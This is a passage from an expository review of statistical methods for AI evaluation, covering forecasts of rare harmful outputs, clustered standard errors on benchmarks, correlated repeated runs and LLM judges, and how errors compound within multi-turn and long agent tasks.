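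This does not mean that a vehicle with a crash on its record is safer than one without. The crash only rules out one explanation for the crash-free miles, and only under a model in which each outcome depends directly on just the one before it. Salako and Zhao acknowledge that the Klotz model can't represent dependence that comes and goes over longer periods, such as with seasonal bad weather, or changes caused by software updates. A fleet tested only in summer could have several isolated failures without providing any evidence of how it handles ice.

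### Forecasting rare behaviour of language models

Developers of language models have another source of information about failures they have not yet seen. Because answers are partly random, a prompt that produced a safe answer once might produce a harmful one on another attempt. *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) calls the chance of a harmful answer the prompt's elicitation probability. A test prompt can have an elicitation probability of one in 10,000 even if its only recorded answer was harmless, and a developer learns more from that probability than from the harmless answer alone.

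Their method extrapolates from the largest of these probabilities. Let Q(n) be the elicitation probability that one prompt in n exceeds, so Q(1,000) is roughly the highest to expect among 1,000 prompts. The method converts each elicitation probability p into a score, −ln(−ln p), which increases with p. According to extreme value theory, the branch of statistics that deals with maxima, the largest of many independent draws tends to follow one of three types of distribution. Jones and colleagues assume that the scores follow the Gumbel type. The logarithm of the share of prompts above a given score then falls in a straight line as the score rises. They fit this line to the ten highest scores in the test and extend it to estimate Q(n) for larger numbers of prompts.

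Suppose the fitted line gives Q(100) = 0.0001 and Q(1,000) = 0.001. The values of −ln p are 9.2 and 6.9, so each tenfold increase in prompts reduces −ln p by a quarter. Extending the line gives 5.2 and 3.9, or elicitation probabilities of about 0.6% for the worst of 10,000 prompts and 2% for the worst of 100,000.

Jones and colleagues checked such forecasts by using tests of 100 to 1,000 prompts to predict the worst among 10,000 to 90,000. For harmful information, 72% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value. But the average error was 1.7 orders of magnitude, or a factor of about 50, so some misses must have been very large. The forecasts were too low 34% of the time, compared with 72% for a simpler method that fitted a normal distribution to all the scores.

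These results depend on how the prompts were drawn. For each topic, a language model wrote 100,000 prompts independently from the same instructions, and the researchers divided them into test and deployment sets. The two sets therefore came from one distribution by design. To calculate the chance of at least one harmful answer among n prompts, they multiplied the chances that each prompt would produce none:

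chance of at least one = 1 − (1−p₁)(1−p₂)…(1−pₙ)

This treats the answers as independent once the prompts are fixed. Jones and colleagues simulated their largest deployments, of 500,000 prompts, by drawing repeatedly from the same 100,000 prompts. They did not test what happens when the distribution changes, and they note that people who misuse a model may adapt their prompts to it.

Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, improve how we measure the probability that a prompt produces a harmful answer. In most of their experiments, Jones and colleagues had used the probability of one particular harmful sentence, because sampling enough complete answers took too much computation. Angell and colleagues use importance sampling, which generates answers from an altered model that produces harmful ones more often. They weight each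 harmful answer by the ratio of its probability under the original model to its probability under the altered one, and count harmless answers as zero. The average over all answers is an unbiased estimate for the original model. This method matched ordinary sampling with 10 to 20 times fewer answers, and 500 answers were enough to estimate probabilities of around one in 10,000.

To move from single prompts to a deployment, they calculate the chance that at least one of n new prompts has an elicitation probability above a level τ. If F(τ) is the share of prompts at or below τ, this chance is

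1 − F(τ)^n

The formula assumes that prompts are independent and come from the same distribution as the test prompts. It is the rule of three in reverse. If one prompt in 10,000 lies above τ, 30,000 prompts have a 95% chance of including at least one such prompt. Angell and colleagues take F directly from their test prompts instead of fitting a Gumbel tail, so their calculation can't give probabilities for levels above the highest they measured.

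Angell and colleagues' check on unseen prompts was easier than a real deployment would be. They took 309 questions, had a language model reword each one 25 times, and put a random 30% of the 7,725 rewordings in the test set and the rest in the deployment set. Practically every question therefore had versions in both sets, so the check only tested forecasts on new wordings of familiar questions. Keeping all versions of a question in the same set would have made it stricter. The check was still meaningful, because rewording a question could change the chance of a harmful answer by several orders of magnitude. The experiments covered only single prompts, and Angell and colleagues point out that extending them to conversations would require a model of how users respond to each answer.

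### When extremes arrive together

In real use, high-risk prompts are likely to arrive together, for example because one person tries several versions of the same request. Extreme value theory describes this with the extremal index, θ, a number between 0 and 1. (It has nothing to do with the assessor's confidence θ above.) Buriticá, Meyer and colleagues (2021), in *Some Variations on the Extremal Index*, give the basic approximation for the maximum of n dependent values that share a distribution F:

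chance that the maximum is at most u ≈ F(u)^(nθ)

The maximum of n dependent values therefore behaves like the maximum of nθ independent ones. Under suitable conditions, θ is one divided by the average number of extreme values in a cluster. In an example from Buriticá and colleagues, each value in a sequence is the largest of three neighbouring random numbers, so every very large number appears three times in a row and θ is 1/3.

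If the high-risk prompts in the earlier example came in threes, 30,000 prompts would count as 10,000 independent ones, and the chance of seeing at least one high-risk prompt would be 63% instead of 95%. The expected number of high-risk prompts would still be three. A forecast that ignores clustering therefore overstates the chance that any extreme prompt will arrive and understates how many will come together if one does. With θ = 0.1, the worst of 100,000 prompts would be about as bad as the worst of 10,000 independent ones, which in the example above is 0.6% instead of 2%. If the test's ten highest scores come from three users, the fitted line depends on little more than three independent observations.

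Ordinary correlation is a poor guide to θ. Buriticá and colleagues compare sequences in which each value is a fixed multiple of the previous one plus random noise. With a multiple of 0.9, neighbouring values have a correlation of 0.9. If the noise is normally distributed, θ is still 1, so sufficiently extreme values occur as if they were independent. If the noise follows Student's t distribution with four degrees of freedom, which produces very large values more often, their formula gives θ = 1 − 0.9⁴ = 0.34, so extreme values occur in clusters of about three. The effective sample size for an average therefore can't be used as the effective number of prompts when forecasting the worst one.

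The Klotz model fits the same pattern. Its bursts contain 1/(1−λ) failures on average, so θ is 1−λ. The bound of 3/(n(1−λ)) is therefore the rule of three with nθ in place of n. At λ = 1, θ is zero and the effective number of tests no longer grows with n. Buriticá and colleagues' results exclude such cases because they assume that distant parts of the sequence are nearly independent and that the sequence doesn't stay at extreme levels for too long. A fault that lasts for the whole test would violate both assumptions.

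Elicitation probabilities can show clustering before any failure has happened, which a record containing only successes cannot do. *Extreme Value Analysis for Finite, Multivariate and Correlated Systems* (2026), which uses financial data as its example, describes each extreme value as either belonging to an existing cluster, with probability 1−θ, or starting a new one. A developer could estimate elicitation probabilities for logged prompts in order of arrival, then use the share of high-risk prompts that closely follow another high-risk prompt to estimate 1−θ. This only works with prompts from real use, because prompts that a model wrote independently for a test contain no information about how users' requests cluster.

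## What benchmark data show about related questions and repeated runs

Many benchmarks contain clusters of related questions, unlike sets of prompts that a model writes independently. Benchmark makers write several questions about one text, translate one problem into ten languages or generate dozens of questions from one rule. Researchers also run the same question many times. Published results show how far related questions and repeated runs can distort an estimate.

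### Questions that share a text or a rule

The usual remedy for related questions is the clustered standard error, which Miller borrows from the social sciences. The analyst doesn't have to supply a value for ρ or assume that clusters are equally large, because the method estimates the dependence from the scores themselves. Let d be the difference between a question's score and the average score. The calculation takes the square of the ordinary standard error and adds the product of the two differences for every pair of questions in the same cluster:

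(clustered standard error)² = (ordinary standard error)² + (1/n²) · Σ dᵢ·dⱼ

The sum counts each pair twice, once in each order. Suppose a model averages 80% on a reading test with ten questions per passage. If it gets all ten questions on one passage wrong, every d for that passage is −0.8, and the 90 ordered pairs add 57.6 to the sum. A passage with ten right answers adds 3.6, and one with eight right and two wrong subtracts 1.6. If questions about the same passage were unrelated, these additions and subtractions would roughly cancel. The method still assumes that the passages are independent of each other.

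Miller calculated both kinds of standard error for Anthropic models on three benchmarks. DROP and RACE-H ask several questions about each passage, and MGSM contains 250 school mathematics problems, each in ten languages.

| Benchmark | Questions | Clusters | Ordinary standard error | Clustered standard error | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DROP | 9,622 | 588 | 0.44 | 1.34 | 3.05 |
| MGSM | 2,500 | 250 | 0.86 | 1.62 | 1.88 |
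| RACE-H | 3,498 | 1,045 | 0.46 | 0.51 | 1.10 |

Squaring the ratios gives design effects of about 9.3, 3.5 and 1.2. DROP's 9,622 questions therefore give the same precision as about 1,030 independent questions, and RACE-H's 3,498 give the same precision as nearly 2,900.

The difference comes partly from cluster size, since DROP averages 16 questions per passage and RACE-H only three, but the correlations also differ. The formula 1 + (m−1)ρ implies a ρ of about 0.54 for DROP, 0.28 for MGSM and 0.09 for RACE-H. (These values are too high if some passages have many more questions than others.) If RACE-H and DROP swapped cluster sizes but kept their own correlations, both ratios would be about 1.5. The number of questions per passage alone therefore doesn't predict the correction.

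Miller concludes that the published confidence intervals for the Llama 3 models on reading-comprehension benchmarks were probably too narrow. All these figures are for models from 2024 or earlier. The correlation depends on both the model and the test, so newer models could give different ratios on the same benchmarks.

The correction is even larger for the maintenance benchmark *DiagnosticIQ*, which tested 29 language models in 2026. Its 6,690 questions come from only 118 rules about air handlers, chillers and other equipment. A program split each rule into the combinations of sensor readings that would trigger it, then paired each combination with different answer options. A model that knows the right repair for a rule tends to get most versions of the question right, so the full set provides only about as much information as 130 independent questions. The top three models score within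 one point of each other, and statistical tests at the level of rules can't separate them. Larger effects are still detectable, such as the leading model's 13.8-point drop when questions had ten answer options instead of four.

An analyst can also overcorrect for dependence. In *Who Gets Named*, answers to the same prompt had a correlation of 0.26, and each prompt belonged to only one of the groups being compared. For one comparison between query languages, the design effect was 3.83 when calculated within each language and 5.35 when the two were pooled. Pooling counts the difference between the languages, which the study was trying to measure, as extra noise between prompts. The same mistake in analyzing a product log could hide a real difference between two groups of customers.

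### Relations that nobody labelled

Questions can be related even if a benchmark doesn't sort them into groups. Ailem, Marazopoulou and colleagues (2024), in *Examining the robustness of LLM evaluation to the distributional assumptions of benchmarks*, looked for such relations using only the models' scores. They arranged the scores in a performance matrix, with one row per question and one column per model. Two questions have similar rows if the same models succeed on both.

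Ailem and colleagues used a permutation test to check whether the similarities could be due to chance. They shuffled each model's column of scores separately, which keeps the model's average but breaks any link between different models' results on the same question. They then compared the similarities between questions (the rows) in the real matrix with those in many shuffled ones. They report significant correlations on all four benchmarks, three of which (ANLI, HellaSwag and CommonsenseQA) test reasoning and common sense, while the fourth, CNN/Daily Mail, tests summaries of news stories. The correlations were not significant on every measure. On HellaSwag, for example, the 95th percentile of similarity was no higher than in the shuffled data.

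This result could occur even if the questions satisfied the i.i.d. assumption. Suppose someone draws questions independently from a pool where every model can answer half of the questions and no model can answer the rest. In the unshuffled matrix, any two rows would be either identical or complete opposites. After shuffling, most pairs of rows would match for about half of the models. The permutation test would therefore detect a very strong pattern, even though the questions were drawn independently. The test detects that the same questions are hard for different models, which is compatible with i.i.d. scores as long as the questions are a random sample.

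Ailem and colleagues then tested how much the scores depend on the mix of questions, which matters more for deployed systems. They drew 100,000 random sets of weights for the questions and recalculated every score. Scores changed by up to 10% on the three reasoning benchmarks and by up to 3% on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, the two best models swapped places in about half of the draws.

Independent questions would produce about the same 10% figure. Randomly reweighting questions in this way, which statisticians call the Bayesian bootstrap, reproduces ordinary sampling error. A model that scores 80% on 1,200 questions has a standard error of about 1.2 points, and the highest and lowest of 100,000 reweighted scores would be about ten points apart. The swaps on ANLI mean the top two models were practically tied.

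Weights based on the structure of the results are more informative. Ailem and colleagues grouped questions by which models succeeded on them, then either kept only the most central question in each group or weighted questions by their distance from that question. Some models moved by as many as five places in rankings of up to 14. Some of this movement is probably noise, because keeping one question per group makes the benchmark much smaller. But if the mix of questions differs from real use, the average itself is wrong, and a wider error bar doesn't correct it. Ailem and colleagues argue that no single set of weights is right for everyone, because each application has its own distribution of prompts.

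They also looked for the cause of the similarities. Prompts with similar meanings tended to get similar results only on CNN/Daily Mail. On ANLI, results tended to be similar when people had given similar explanations of why a model had gone wrong. Several of these explanations mentioned arithmetic, for instance. A company that groups its logged tasks by topic could therefore miss groups of tasks that fail together.

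The models in this study were GPT-4, Claude 2, Llama 2 and others from that period or earlier, so the particular changes in rank are not evidence about current systems.

### Votes on prompts that hardly ever repeat

Clustering by prompt makes almost no difference to standard errors calculated from votes on Chatbot Arena, a website where people enter a prompt, compare answers from two anonymous models and pick the better one. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* compared ordinary standard errors with clustered ones, which allow any correlation between votes on the same prompt. The median ratio between the two was 1.000, and the 99th percentile was below 1.001.

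This is because users hardly ever repeated a prompt. Among pairs of models with at least 200 decisive votes, more than 99.9% of the clusters contained a single vote. A cluster with one vote has no pairs of votes, so it adds nothing to the sum in the clustered formula, even if votes on the same prompt would be strongly correlated.

The study concludes that comparisons between models fail because people's preferences are nearly even, not because votes are dependent. This is convincing for dependence between votes on the same prompt. But votes from the same person can also be dependent, and clustering by prompt can't reveal this. For example, someone who likes long answers will favour the wordier model on every prompt they enter.

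Even a very small correlation of this kind would matter. According to the same study, detecting a preference of 55% to 45% with 90% probability takes 1,051 independent votes. If any two votes on the same pair of models had a correlation of 0.0001, it would take 1,174. With a correlation of 0.001, no number would be enough. Treating all votes as one cluster is deliberately pessimistic, but a ratio of 1.000 for shared prompts doesn't rule out such a correlation.

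### Running the same task again

Running a question again produces a new answer but not a new question. Miller recommends averaging the K answers to each question and calculating the standard error from those averages, because treating all the answers as separate draws gives the wrong error bar. If the chance of a correct answer varies uniformly between 0 and 1 across questions, the variance of the score falls to

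(1 + 2/K)/3

of its value with one answer per question. Two answers reduce the variance by a third and four reduce it by half, but no number of answers can reduce it by more than two thirds. A benchmark with endlessly repeated questions is then as informative as one with three times as many questions and one answer to each.

Failing to distinguish prompts from responses can also make a published failure rate ambiguous. Kaur gives the example of Anthropic's 2023 report on Claude 2, which counted four of 328 prompts as having a response more harmful than a reference refusal. The testers had sampled five responses to each prompt, or 1,640 in total. If one bad response was enough to flag a prompt, the share of bad responses could be anywhere from 0.24% to 1.2%. Users receive responses, so they would want to know that share, but it can't be calculated from the published count.

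Repeated runs of a benchmark can make a score look more precise than it is. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* describes ten runs of several coding agents on the 500 tasks of SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of real software problems. One agent, based on the model DeepSWE, averaged 34.4%, with a standard deviation of 1.5 points between runs. Another, based on Devstral-2, averaged 63.5%, with a standard deviation of 1.1. For 500 independent tasks, the usual formula gives a standard deviation of about 2.1 points in both cases. The scores varied less than that because every run used the same 500 tasks. An error bar based on this variation applies to rerunning the same benchmark and is too narrow for a new set of tasks.

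The difference between the two standard deviations also gives a rough estimate of the correlation between runs of the same task:

ρ ≈ 1 − (1.5/2.1)² ≈ 0.5 for DeepSWE

For Devstral-2 the same calculation gives about 0.74. Its 5,000 runs are therefore worth roughly 650 independent tasks, and the other agent's 5,000 runs are worth roughly 900. These figures are approximate because ten runs don't determine a standard deviation very precisely.

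Repeated runs of a system on the same task also have the same outcome more often than a model based only on task length predicts. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalyses results from METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, covering 228 software tasks and 26 AI systems. METR records how long each task takes a skilled human and fits a curve that relates this time to each system's chance of success. Nguyen and Fithian calculated that if the fitted curves were correct and every run was independent, all of a system's runs on a task would have the same outcome in about 60% of cases. The actual share was 83%.

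The calculation set each system's success rate on a task to the value its curve gives for how long the task takes people. It therefore treated all tasks that take people equally long as equally hard for the system. Suppose a system always solves one half-hour task and never solves another. The curve might give it a 50% chance on both, which implies that all four runs of a task would agree only 12.5% of the time. They would actually always agree, even if the runs were independent.

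The gap between 60% and 83% therefore includes differences in difficulty between equally long tasks and can't show that one run influences another. Nguyen and Fithian assume that runs are independent once the system's true success rate on the task is known. Their full model adds a correlation parameter for the variation that human time, task family and the system's general ability don't explain. As a result, the model gives a task with many runs less weight than it would if every run were new evidence.

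Nguyen and Fithian also fitted a simpler model that kept the independence assumption but let the curve bend. It too predicted held-out results better than the baseline on all 12 of their measures, so dependence between tasks doesn't seem to be the main problem with METR's original estimates. For the error bars on these comparisons, they treated the 79 families of similar tasks, rather than the 228 tasks, as the independent units.

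### How often every run succeeds

The gap between the share of tasks an agent completes at least once and the share it completes every time shows how much tasks differ. In *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents*, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues (2026) tested agents that operate a desktop computer on the OSWorld benchmark. An agent based on OpenAI's GPT-5 succeeded at least once in ten runs (Pass@10) on about 78% of tasks and succeeded in all ten on about 36%. It failed every time on about 22% of tasks and had mixed results on the other 42%.

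If every task had the same chance of success and runs were independent, a Pass@10 of 78% would require a 14% success rate, while a pass^10 of 36% would require 90%. No single rate fits both figures, so some tasks must be far easier for the agent than others. But on 42% of tasks the agent succeeded in some runs and failed in others, so the task alone often doesn't determine the outcome.

The same pattern appears in other agents. The last column in this table is the average success rate to the power k.

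| Model | Benchmark | k | Average success | pass^k, measured | pass^k, assuming independence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | OSWorld | 3 | 57.6% | 45.4% | 19.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | OSWorld | 3 | 70.2% | 61.2% | 34.6% |
| Kimi 2.5 | OSWorld | 3 | 50.8% | 35.7% | 13.1% |
| DeepSWE | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 34.4% | 15.5% | 0.5% |
| Devstral-2 | SWE-bench Verified | 5 | 63.5% | 49.1% | 10.3% |

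For DeepSWE, the measured figure is about 30 times what it would be under independence. Under independence, DeepSWE would solve 88% of tasks at least once in five attempts, but it solved 52.9%.

Repeated runs may agree partly because they start from identical conditions. Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues repeated some runs after making cosmetic changes to the desktop that didn't affect the task. The share of tasks that Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed in all three runs fell from 61.2% to 55.7%. For GPT-5 it fell from 45.4% to 41.6%, though that change was not statistically significant, and for Kimi 2.5 it hardly changed. Claude's average success rate also fell, from 70.2% to 67.5%, so the changes made some tasks harder as well as making outcomes less consistent. Someone who gives an agent the same job every week won't have an identical screen each time, so a benchmark that resets the computer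 to the same state before every run may overstate how consistent the agent will be.

Rewriting the tasks to state exactly what counted as success also raised GPT-5's pass^3, from 45.4% to 57.6%. Removing the randomness from text generation raised pass^3 for two smaller models but lowered it for a third. All three still failed on some runs of tasks that they completed on others.

### When the grader repeats its mistakes

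Many evaluations use a language model to decide whether an answer is correct, and some ask it several times to reduce the effect of chance. Zhang and Martinez (2026), in *Quantifying and Correcting Measurement Error in LLM-Generated Classifications*, tested how much the extra verdicts help. Seven open-weight models with 1 to 32 billion parameters judged whether 250 answers to reasoning questions matched a reference answer. Each model gave ten verdicts per answer under each of three prompts, 52,500 in total.

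Verdicts on the same answer would agree to some extent even if the grader's mistakes were independent, because a good grader usually accepts right answers and rejects wrong ones. Zhang and Martinez therefore measured the correlation separately among the right answers and among the wrong ones. On the main set of 150 answers, it ranged from 0.50 to 0.93, so ten verdicts were equivalent to only 1.07 to 1.81 independent ones. For the least correlated grader in their table, twenty verdicts would be equivalent to 1.89 independent ones, and no number of verdicts could exceed 1.99. The two highest correlations under the standard prompt came from models with 1 billion and 26 billion parameters, so larger models did not consistently give less correlated verdicts.

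Assuming independent verdicts can also bias estimates of how often the grader is wrong. Without human labels, statisticians sometimes estimate a grader's error rates from how often its verdicts on the same item disagree. This method treats a grader that nearly always agrees with itself as accurate, because independent mistakes would cause disagreement. It therefore misses mistakes that the grader repeats every time. Zhang and Martinez applied the method to 42 combinations of model, prompt and dataset. It underestimated the total error rate in all 42, and its 95% intervals for the share of wrong answers accepted never contained the true value.

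Allowing for correlation helped a great deal on the main set, where 90% of those intervals then contained the true value, partly because they were much wider. The method still failed when the grader could barely distinguish right answers from wrong ones.

Asking different models helps more than asking one model again, but the gains are still small. *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) reports that nine models had an average error correlation of 0.39 and were equivalent to 2.2 to 2.5 independent votes across three datasets. The last four models added only 0.22 of a vote. *SynthAVE* (2026), a study of automatic labels for online shopping, used 21 combinations of model and prompt. Errors had a correlation of 0.53 within a model family and 0.34 between families, and all 21 combinations together were equivalent to about 2.6 independent votes.

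The panel in *SynthAVE* was more accurate than any of its members, but in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, the best single judge beat the panel by 6.5 and 2.5 points on two datasets and was about as accurate on the third. A majority vote can overrule a very good judge when it is right as well as correct a poor one when it is wrong, so the number of effective votes isn't enough to tell whether a panel will be more accurate than its best judge.

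Adding tasks to a test can't remove the effect of shared grading errors on a reliability estimate. If a grader accepts every report with a particular kind of invented citation, a longer test will contain more of those reports, and the grader will count them all as successes.

### Clusters that come from how a test was built

Benchmark designers decide how large the clusters are. *DiagnosticIQ* sampled up to ten wrong options at a time when generating questions from a rule, and notes that a larger setting would have produced more questions. Halving the number of questions per rule would have roughly halved the design effect but barely changed the effective number of questions. Similarly, MGSM has clusters of ten because it translates each problem into ten languages, though few users ask the same question in ten languages.

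Miller's ratios therefore can't serve as correction factors for a deployed product. Suppose a company offers an assistant that answers questions about documents, and two answers about the same document have a correlation of 0.54, as on DROP. The design effect from shared documents is 1 if users ask one question per document and about 27 if they ask 50. The company would have to check its own logs to find out how many they ask, and those logs may also contain clusters that the benchmark lacks, such as users and days.

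Even the 0.54 might not apply when a user asks all the questions about a document in one conversation. It reflects how hard a passage is for the model but leaves out the session effects that can arise in such a conversation.

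## Experiments on tasks that share a session or a memory

Failures can cluster in a session for two reasons. The whole session may be hard, for example because the user uploaded a badly scanned contract, or an early failure may cause later ones because the model builds on its own wrong answer. Starting a new session clears the wrong answer, but the user still has the bad scan, so it helps only in the second case.

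You can't always tell from a log of outcomes whether failures make later failures more likely or sessions just have different failure rates. Suppose failure rates differ between sessions as they did between users in the earlier beta-distribution example, with an average of 5% and ρ = 0.1. After one failure, the chance that the next task fails is again 14.5%, although no failure affects any other. A process called Pólya's urn gives the same figures, but in it each failure does make later failures more likely. The urn starts with 0.45 units of red and 8.55 units of white, and each task fails with a probability equal to the red share. A failure adds one unit of red, and a success adds one unit of white. After one failure, the red share is therefore 1.45/10, or 14.5%.

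Every sequence of outcomes has the same probability under both processes, so no statistical test on the outcomes can tell them apart, including tests that shuffle their order. An experiment can tell them apart by replacing the failed first task in the history with a successful one. The chance that the next task fails then stays the same in the first process but falls to 4.5% in the urn.

### Planting errors in the history

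Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, ran this kind of experiment with a deliberately simple task. Each model received a dictionary that gave common five-letter words values between −99 and 99. In every turn, it received one word, looked up its value and added it to a running total. A turn counted as correct if the model updated its previous total correctly, even when that total was already wrong. All but the smallest models were nearly perfect on the first turn, but accuracy per turn fell as the conversation went on.

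To find out why, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with artificial ones that contained a chosen share of errors. A drop in accuracy from turn 1 to turn 100 with an error-free history would be due to the length of the conversation, and any further drop as the share of errors rose would be due to the errors. They found both effects. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, such as DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2, were almost perfect at turn 100 after an error-free history, but they did worse the more errors the history contained. They call this effect of earlier errors self-conditioning. A plausible explanation is that language models learn to continue text in the most likely way, and a history full of mistakes is likely to continue with another one.

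Qwen3 models that reason before answering did not show self-conditioning. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed about the same even when every earlier answer was wrong. This may be because their training rewards correct results, or because the software removes their earlier reasoning from the history. Most leading models now reason before answering, so self-conditioning may be weaker in current products than in the models that showed it most clearly.

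Showing a non-reasoning model only its most recent turns also helped, and shorter windows helped more. This suits a running total, which needs only the last value from earlier turns, but an assistant that forgets what the user said ten turns ago will fail in other ways. Asking models to recheck their earlier answers worked less well, partly because the checks contained errors and filled up the context.

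Self-conditioning makes new mistakes more likely, but an old mistake can also persist. In *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026), Qwen3-8B processed a ledger of 400 records without reasoning. Each answer had to include the count of records so far and, for most records, the sum of two numbers in the current record. In one experiment, Serval added 10 to a count in the model's history at about step 100. All 20 runs carried the error forward. When a reminder of the correct count preceded every later message, all 20 runs returned to the correct count within two steps.

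The count depends on earlier answers, while the sum depends only on the current message. Without added text, the count was never wrong in 8,000 steps. With a block of irrelevant text before each record, the count went wrong in all 20 runs, but the sum's error rate showed no clear change (0.8% without the block and 0.6% with it). The chance of a first counting error was about 0.7% per step, but once the count was wrong it rarely became correct again, so these 20 runs produced 5,072 wrong counts in 8,000 answers.

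Recorded agent failures often follow this pattern. In *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2026) used a language model to annotate 95 failed runs, mostly by teams of agents. The median fault occurred 18% of the way through the run. In 72% of the runs, the record contained evidence of the mistake before the final failure, and in 88% of those cases no agent acted on it. But restoring the agent's earlier state would have been enough in only 35 runs. In 56 others, the fault lay in a plan or policy that the restored agent would have followed again. Those runs are closer to a hard session than to a chain of errors. The sample contains only failures, so it can't show how often agents recover from early faults.

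### Instructions that arrive in pieces

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) changed how much of an instruction a model receives at once by splitting instructions from existing benchmarks into pieces. Another language model played the user and revealed at most one piece per turn. In one school mathematics problem, the simulated user first asks how long it will take a boy to get ready for a snowball fight. Later messages add that he makes 20 snowballs an hour and that two melt every 15 minutes.

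Laban and colleagues tested 15 models on six kinds of task. Average performance fell from 90% when models received the complete instruction at once to 65% when they received it in pieces during a conversation. For each instruction, the best conversations were only slightly worse with the pieces, but the gap between the best and worst conversations grew considerably. Models often guessed at missing details, proposed a solution too early and then relied on it. This suggests that errors cause later errors, since the same pieces sometimes led to a good answer and sometimes didn't. The evidence is less direct than in the running-total experiment, because the researchers didn't plant or remove the early guesses.

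*Intent Mismatch Causes LLMs to Get Lost in Multi-Turn Conversation* (2026) objects that Laban and colleagues presented the pieces of each problem in random order, which can make a problem incoherent, and uses a fixed order instead. However, Laban and colleagues describe a simulated user that always starts with the main question and then picks whichever piece best fits the conversation. They also saw performance drop in conversations of only two turns, where the order can vary little.

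Newer models still show the effect, but its size varies widely. *LLMs Get Lost in Evolving User Intent* (2026) tested conversations in which users also revise their requests, and found that models lost up to about 30% of their single-turn accuracy. The largest drop it names was for DeepSeek V3.2 on a database benchmark, and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.5 did worse as the changes became more complex. *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?* (2026) examined systems that look up documents before answering. Some lost accuracy when the question was simply reworded as a series of clues, so having several turns did not cause that loss. Others found the right documents but failed to use them across turns, and at least one model kept nearly all of its single-turn performance. In *MIRAGE* (2026), a test of how assistants use evidence from earlier in a conversation, GPT-5 was nearly stable, while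 Claude 4.5 Haiku and several open-weight models lost more.

All the turns in each of these conversations belong to a single task, so the 25-point loss lowers the average success rate on such tasks but doesn't measure dependence between separate tasks. Laban and colleagues similarly distinguish episodic conversations, in which each turn contains a subtask that can be scored on its own, and argue that benchmarks built from them overestimate how well models cope with incomplete instructions.

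### The same first steps in a longer task

Asking for more work can also lower accuracy before anything has gone wrong. Zhao (2026), in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*, gave two open reasoning models a chain of small calculations. Each step multiplies the previous result by one listed number and adds another:

xₖ = aₖ · xₖ₋₁ + bₖ

The short version of each problem was identical to the first half of the long version. Each experiment used 100 new problems and ran each version eight times. A run counted as correct only if it got every step in the shared first half right. In all four preregistered experiments, asking for twice as many steps lowered the share of correct runs.

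| Experiment | Model | Steps requested | Accuracy lost on the shared steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 15.5 points |
| Replication, two sampling settings | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 14.0 and 12.8 points |
| Decomposition | Qwen3-8B | 24 or 48 | 9.5 points |
| Second model | gpt-oss-20b | 48 or 96 | 31.5 points |

In the pilot, 697 of 800 short runs got the first 24 steps right, compared with 573 of 800 long runs. Errors in earlier answers can't explain the difference, because a run fails the test at its first wrong step, when all its earlier answers were right.

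The long version has longer lists of numbers than the short one and also asks for more results. To separate these two effects, Zhao added versions with long or short lists that asked only for the first half. For Qwen3-8B, the longer lists lowered the score by 11.5 points, more than the total loss of 9.5. Asking for more results lowered it by another 1.3 points, which could easily be chance, and a sentence that appeared only in the added versions accounts for the remaining −3.3 points of the loss. For gpt-oss-20b, the longer lists accounted for 16.9 of the 31.5 points lost, or about half, and asking for more results accounted for 11.4.

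The longer lists added only 144 tokens (short pieces of text) to Qwen3-8B's prompt, far less than studies of long contexts usually examine. They also led the model to write about 40% more, so the loss of accuracy could come from finding numbers in a longer list or from a longer chain of reasoning. When Zhao gave Qwen3-8B the second half as a new task, starting from the correct intermediate value, its error rate returned to about the level of a short task, so the steps were not harder in themselves. Restarting this way requires someone to have checked the intermediate value.

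The experiments also undermine a common way of interpreting benchmarks such as METR's, in which tasks vary in length. Analysts sometimes use the decline in success on longer tasks to infer how the failure rate changes as an agent works. This assumes that the first steps of a long task are as hard as they would be on their own. Zhao proves that final outcomes alone generally can't show whether a task's length makes its early steps harder. The experiments used two models and one artificial kind of problem, so it is still unknown whether this happens in realistic agent tasks.

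### Correlated errors and long tasks

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, argue that correlated errors make long tasks exponentially worse. If each step fails with probability ε and failures have a positive correlation ρ, they write, the chance of failing a task of T steps is at least of the order of

ε · e^(ρT)

This formula can't hold in general, because it grows without limit and a probability can't exceed 1. With ε = 0.01, ρ = 0.1 and T = 100, it gives about 220.

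The direction is also wrong for the usual kinds of positive correlation if the average error rate stays the same. Suppose 1% of steps contain an error and a task has 100 steps.

| How errors are related | Chance of no errors in 100 steps |
|---|---|
| Independent | 37% |
| Half of all errors are followed immediately by another | 60% |
| The error rate varies between runs (beta distribution, ρ = 0.1) | 79% |
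| Every step in a run has the same outcome | 99% |

When errors cluster, the same number of errors falls in fewer runs, so more runs have none. The same inequality makes pass^k higher than independence predicts, and here it applies to steps instead of repeated runs.

The comparison changes if the 1% error rate holds only until the first mistake. Suppose that each step directly after an error has a 50% chance of another error. The chance of an error-free run is still 37%, because the higher rate applies only after an error, but the expected number of errors in 100 steps rises from 1 to about 1.9. The extra errors hurt an agent that could have corrected one slip but not several, and they lower the average accuracy of later steps. Error-free runs become rarer if the error rate rises before the first mistake, as it did in Zhao's longer problems.

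The measurements in *Beyond pass@1* don't establish the claim either. Khanal and colleagues tested ten open-weight models on 396 tasks in four length categories. Average success fell from 76% on the shortest tasks to 52% on the longest. They compare the results with the success rates expected if steps were independent, which are a model's short-task rate squared for medium tasks and to the fourth power for long ones. Qwen3 30B, for instance, succeeded on 75.8% of short tasks, so the prediction for long tasks is 33%, but it succeeded on only 22%.

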